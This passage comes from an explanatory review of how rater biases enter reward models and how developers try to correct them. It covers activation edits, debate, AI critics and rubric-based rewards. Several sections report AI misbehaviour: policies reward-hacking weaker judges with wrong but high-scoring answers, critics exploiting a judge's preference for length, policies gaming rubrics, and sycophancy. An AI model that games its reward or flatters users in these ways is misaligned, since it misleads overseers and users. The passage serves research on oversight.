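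Papadatos and Freedman left it to later work to test whether their method worsens other qualities of a model's responses. A user's liking for a poem is weak evidence of its quality, so ignoring that opinion probably does little harm. On factual questions, a penalty on all agreement would also discourage correct answers when the user is right.

### Editing the reward model's internal features

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a bias from the activations themselves. For length, they take the average activations for long correct answers and subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p. They then replace each answer's activations h with

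h − α · (p · h) · p.

When α is 1, the edit removes the entire component of h along p. For example, if h is (2, 1) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then p · h is 2 and the new activations are (0.8, −0.6). The final layer computes the reward from the new activations, so the developer does not need to retrain the reward model.

The researchers tested five public reward models, all with natural biases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the matching direction reduced this penalty in every model. In the model with the strongest preference for length, removing the length direction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. When the edited models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

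Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss, but they would have accepted a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the best and fifth-best models on that test.

Some of the directions also carried useful information. The researchers checked whether each model favoured answers marked "high confidence" mainly when those answers were correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between this preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

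The method did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing the agreement direction could not reduce such agreement without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Useful and harmful agreement seem to share much of the same direction.

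### Biases that nobody named

All of these methods need information that the biased votes don't contain, such as a specified attribute, some trusted labels or an assumption about which raters to believe. If the developer specifies only one bias, the others stay. Ferrara and colleagues planted preferences for two kinds of name, and correcting for only one left the other in the policy and removed only part of the one they targeted.

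A correction can also go too far. Developers of several newer reward models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Ferrara and colleagues tried an existing version of DPO with a length penalty on the MultiPref data. At its published strength, the penalty shortened answers to 138 tokens, but the share with formatting such as headings and lists rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO and 58% in the starting model. Raters had favoured formatting as well as length, so the policy could still earn reward by adding more formatting.

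Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a more harmful example in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. One plausible reason is that dropping hedges and qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer.

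Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can give the same results whether the correction succeeds, moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows the intended reward. The difference appears only in the new answers that a policy writes or selects when it optimises the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

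One recommendation is to train at least two different starting models on the corrected reward, then measure the correctness of their answers and any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This takes more compute than scoring a fixed set of answers.

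## Collecting labels with less bias

A developer who is still collecting labels can prevent some bias by asking raters a clearer question, hiring different raters or helping raters check the answers. The developer can also have a model label the answers using written principles.

### Designing the task

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of public reward models, compares labels collected with different amounts of help for raters. The same raters labelled three similar sets of answer pairs, picking the better answer in each pair. Without help, their labels raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. When raters received guidelines and a model-written description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and leading language models, it was 3.2 points.

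Clear criteria helped raters, but giving them the means to check an answer helped more. Raters could consult the language models, so some of the largest gain may reflect the models' output rather than better human judgment. The comparison also tested only the reward model, not a policy.

A rating form can include an instruction to put correctness before style. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters saw a reference answer and two unlabelled responses. They considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. The reference answer probably matters as much as the instruction. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers scored factual errors separately from other faults, and a poor first impression still affected their scores.

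The same form let raters answer "tie" or "cannot judge". Suppose raters see no difference between the answers in 40% of pairs, and pick the longer answer in 65% of those pairs when they have to choose. If length doesn't affect their other choices, longer answers win 56% of all comparisons, and a reward model learns a bonus of about 0.24 points for length. If raters can mark those pairs as ties, the pairs can be left out and the bonus disappears.

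According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), preference datasets rarely offer this option, because a tie seems to contain no useful information. Offering it need not mean losing many labels. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters chose "neutral" in only 7% of about 23,000 judgments. But the option removes only the guesses that raters recognise as guesses, so raters who believe a confidently stated falsehood will not abstain.

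Developers can also ask for a separate score for each answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that direct comparisons favour assertive answers and that separate scores preserve more detail. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people sometimes choose answer A over answer B and then give B the higher score. Comparisons can also take much longer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts spent about 108 hours comparing pairs of paintings but only 7 rating paintings one at a time. Each judgment took a similar time, so the difference came mostly from the number of pairs.

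Raters also judge more reliably when they know what the mistake is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, described them, and then ranked several critiques of each program. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect this was because their labels were less consistent.

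Randomising the order of answers costs almost nothing and turns a preference for one side of the screen into random error.

### Choosing the raters

Experts can help when raters lack knowledge, but they need to know the particular subject. OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. They still caught fewer of the bugs inserted into the programs than ordinary ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

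Developers can also choose raters for their judgment. OpenAI selected labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. This probably makes labels more consistent, but it passes the researchers' tastes on to the reward model.

A more diverse panel of raters should make the labels depend less on one group's tastes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* calls for more datasets with widely recruited raters and a record of who gave each label. These steps do little if the developer then keeps only the majority's choice, or if raters from every group believe the same false claim.

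Another option is to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would produce less sycophantic models, because fewer raters would share the user's mistake.

Suppose 30% of people hold some misconception, and raters choose between an answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it. People who hold the misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, so that is the rate when the users who expressed it do the rating. Everyone else chooses the agreeing answer 30% of the time. If strangers rate the answers instead, they choose the agreeing one in 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30%, or 45%, of comparisons, so the reward model scores the correction higher. If 70% of people held the misconception, strangers would still choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time.

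This is still a conjecture. Raters may also favour agreement because it sounds kind to the user, and strangers can do that as easily as users can. To test the conjecture, researchers could have users and strangers label the same pairs, then train a policy on each set of labels. The result matters because ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers to their own question, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as an example of how companies collect preferences.

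### Critiques and evidence

A model can do some of the checking that raters don't have time to do. In early work described in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who saw a model's critique of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

CriticGPT extended this to code from ChatGPT's training data. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors without one. The critic also flagged nonexistent bugs and trivial issues much more often than people did. The contractors deleted many of these comments, so their reviews contained fewer false claims than the critic's own, but still more than those of people working without it.

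McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique reviewed the answer. In 24% of cases, this reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% figure appears to cover only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have lowered some ratings unfairly. The researchers warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

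Help can mislead raters when it includes a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of ordinary raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the ordinary raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

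The researchers then gave raters ten forms of help from the same AI fact-checker. When raters saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much and followed it when it was wrong. Search results and quotations without a verdict helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people had this help on the difficult sentences.

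As raters gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and help that led them toward an answer made them less accurate, so developers have to keep measuring whether the help works. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies in which people who consulted a model or used other simple strategies did no better overall. The model was already very accurate in those studies, so people had little to add.

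### Debate

A rater who sees one critique may be unable to tell whether it is true. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single copy argued for an answer it had been assigned, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

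The improvement from debate looks larger than it is. The group started below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and guessed at random would also have improved. The percentages imply a group of 92. If that many people guessed at random, their score would be at least as far from 50% as the group's final score about one time in six.

Pooling judgments helped more. Votes weighted by each person's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges built from the same model, discussion could do harm, because in three-judge panels a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%.

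Debate had mixed effects on individual AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the three of five model pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written.

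Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. Nearly all of this improvement came from the first critique, so the later rounds of argument were not worth running for labelling. Five pairings are too few to establish the explanation, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a policy. A Gemini model solved maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions and set the reward. In the ordinary version, the policy soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge scored highly, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. In the debate version, the same policy also learned to write critiques, and a critique earned 1 − r when the solution earned r.

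Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when to stop training. Training with debate used a quarter of the learning rate, which may account for part of the delay in reward hacking.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left critiques too short to explain enough. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. Their judge was a model and their task was maths, so the experiment provides little evidence about training with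 human judges on questions of taste.

### Written principles and AI judges

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates and revises answers according to a written list of principles. Labels from a model cost little, and a developer can change a principle without hiring anyone. But the people who write the principles have their own preferences, and a principle such as "be helpful and avoid harm" doesn't specify how the model should balance the two. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that raters may also struggle to verify that a constitution is right and that the model has applied it correctly.

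AI judges also bring bias back into the labels, since they may have learned from human labels themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial judges chose flattering answers far more often than people did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a preference for longer answers in three of four AI judges, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with human labels can hide such differences. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation labels with those of different groups of people. On most of its datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

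Some biases are particular to models. Earlier work summarised in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that model judges favour their own answers, and perhaps any text they can easily predict, over more accurate text. Developers can also bias a judge through the examples in its prompt. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an unbalanced set of "yes" and "no" examples can inflate its verdicts.

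Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make these biases easier to find by splitting the reward into named parts. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A model scores each answer on the criteria, and the reward is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

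where s is the score on a criterion and w its weight. The experiments used 89 of the criteria. The researchers had a model rank answers with the constitution as its guide, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma 3 still rewarded it when ranking the answers, which produced a positive weight on sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Such a positive weight would be hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could read it and change it.

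They then used each reward to pick the best of several existing answers to each prompt and fine-tuned models on those answers. When the reward penalised sycophancy, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This effect carried over to arguments, although the training used only poems and maths solutions.

The grader scores sycophancy by comparing an answer with new ones generated after removing the user's opinion from the prompt. This avoids penalising honest agreement, which Fein and colleagues could not prevent by editing a reward model's activations.

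The criteria can also block a bias that nobody has noticed in the labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered comparisons of job recommendations to increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped advice about jobs, and even about films, while models trained with the criteria changed little. One criterion measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but none records which of them benefits, so the reward could hardly learn to favour stereotypes.

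This protection depends on what the criteria leave out, but a behaviour missing from the list can also become a new way to gain reward. The models learned from a fixed set of answers, so the experiments don't show how well the criteria would hold up under reinforcement learning, where a policy can search for mistakes in the scoring. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies exploit such rubrics.

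Whoever sets the weights has a great deal of influence. By changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, the researchers moved the models' political lean across a range comparable to that of existing models. Raters' tastes no longer decide matters like political lean by accident, but the developer's tastes may decide them instead.

### Costs and evidence compared

| Approach | Cost | Errors it can reach | Gain shown in |
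|---|---|---|---|
| Better task design | Low for instructions and a tie option, higher if raters look things up | Unclear criteria, forced guesses, some matters of taste | Reward-model scores and one trained critic |
| Different raters | High for experts, moderate for wider recruitment | Missing knowledge (experts), narrow tastes (diverse panels), the user's own mistakes (independent raters) | Neither labels nor trained models in the studies above |
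| Critiques, evidence and debate | A model's work on top of the rater's time | Missing knowledge and overlooked mistakes | Labels with human raters, a trained model with an AI judge |
| AI feedback with principles | Low per label, though one answer may need dozens of scores | Unclear criteria and any taste that someone has named | The behaviour of trained models |

A developer with little money would do best to start by telling raters what to judge, letting them mark ties and showing them the answers in random order. These steps cost almost nothing, and raters need the instructions even when they have better tools. For answers that raters can't check, showing them evidence without a verdict has the best support so far.

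The approaches tested on trained policies mostly used AI judges, partly because of expense. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test of critiques would be to train one policy on assisted human labels and another on unassisted ones, but they considered this too expensive and assumed that better labels would produce a better policy.
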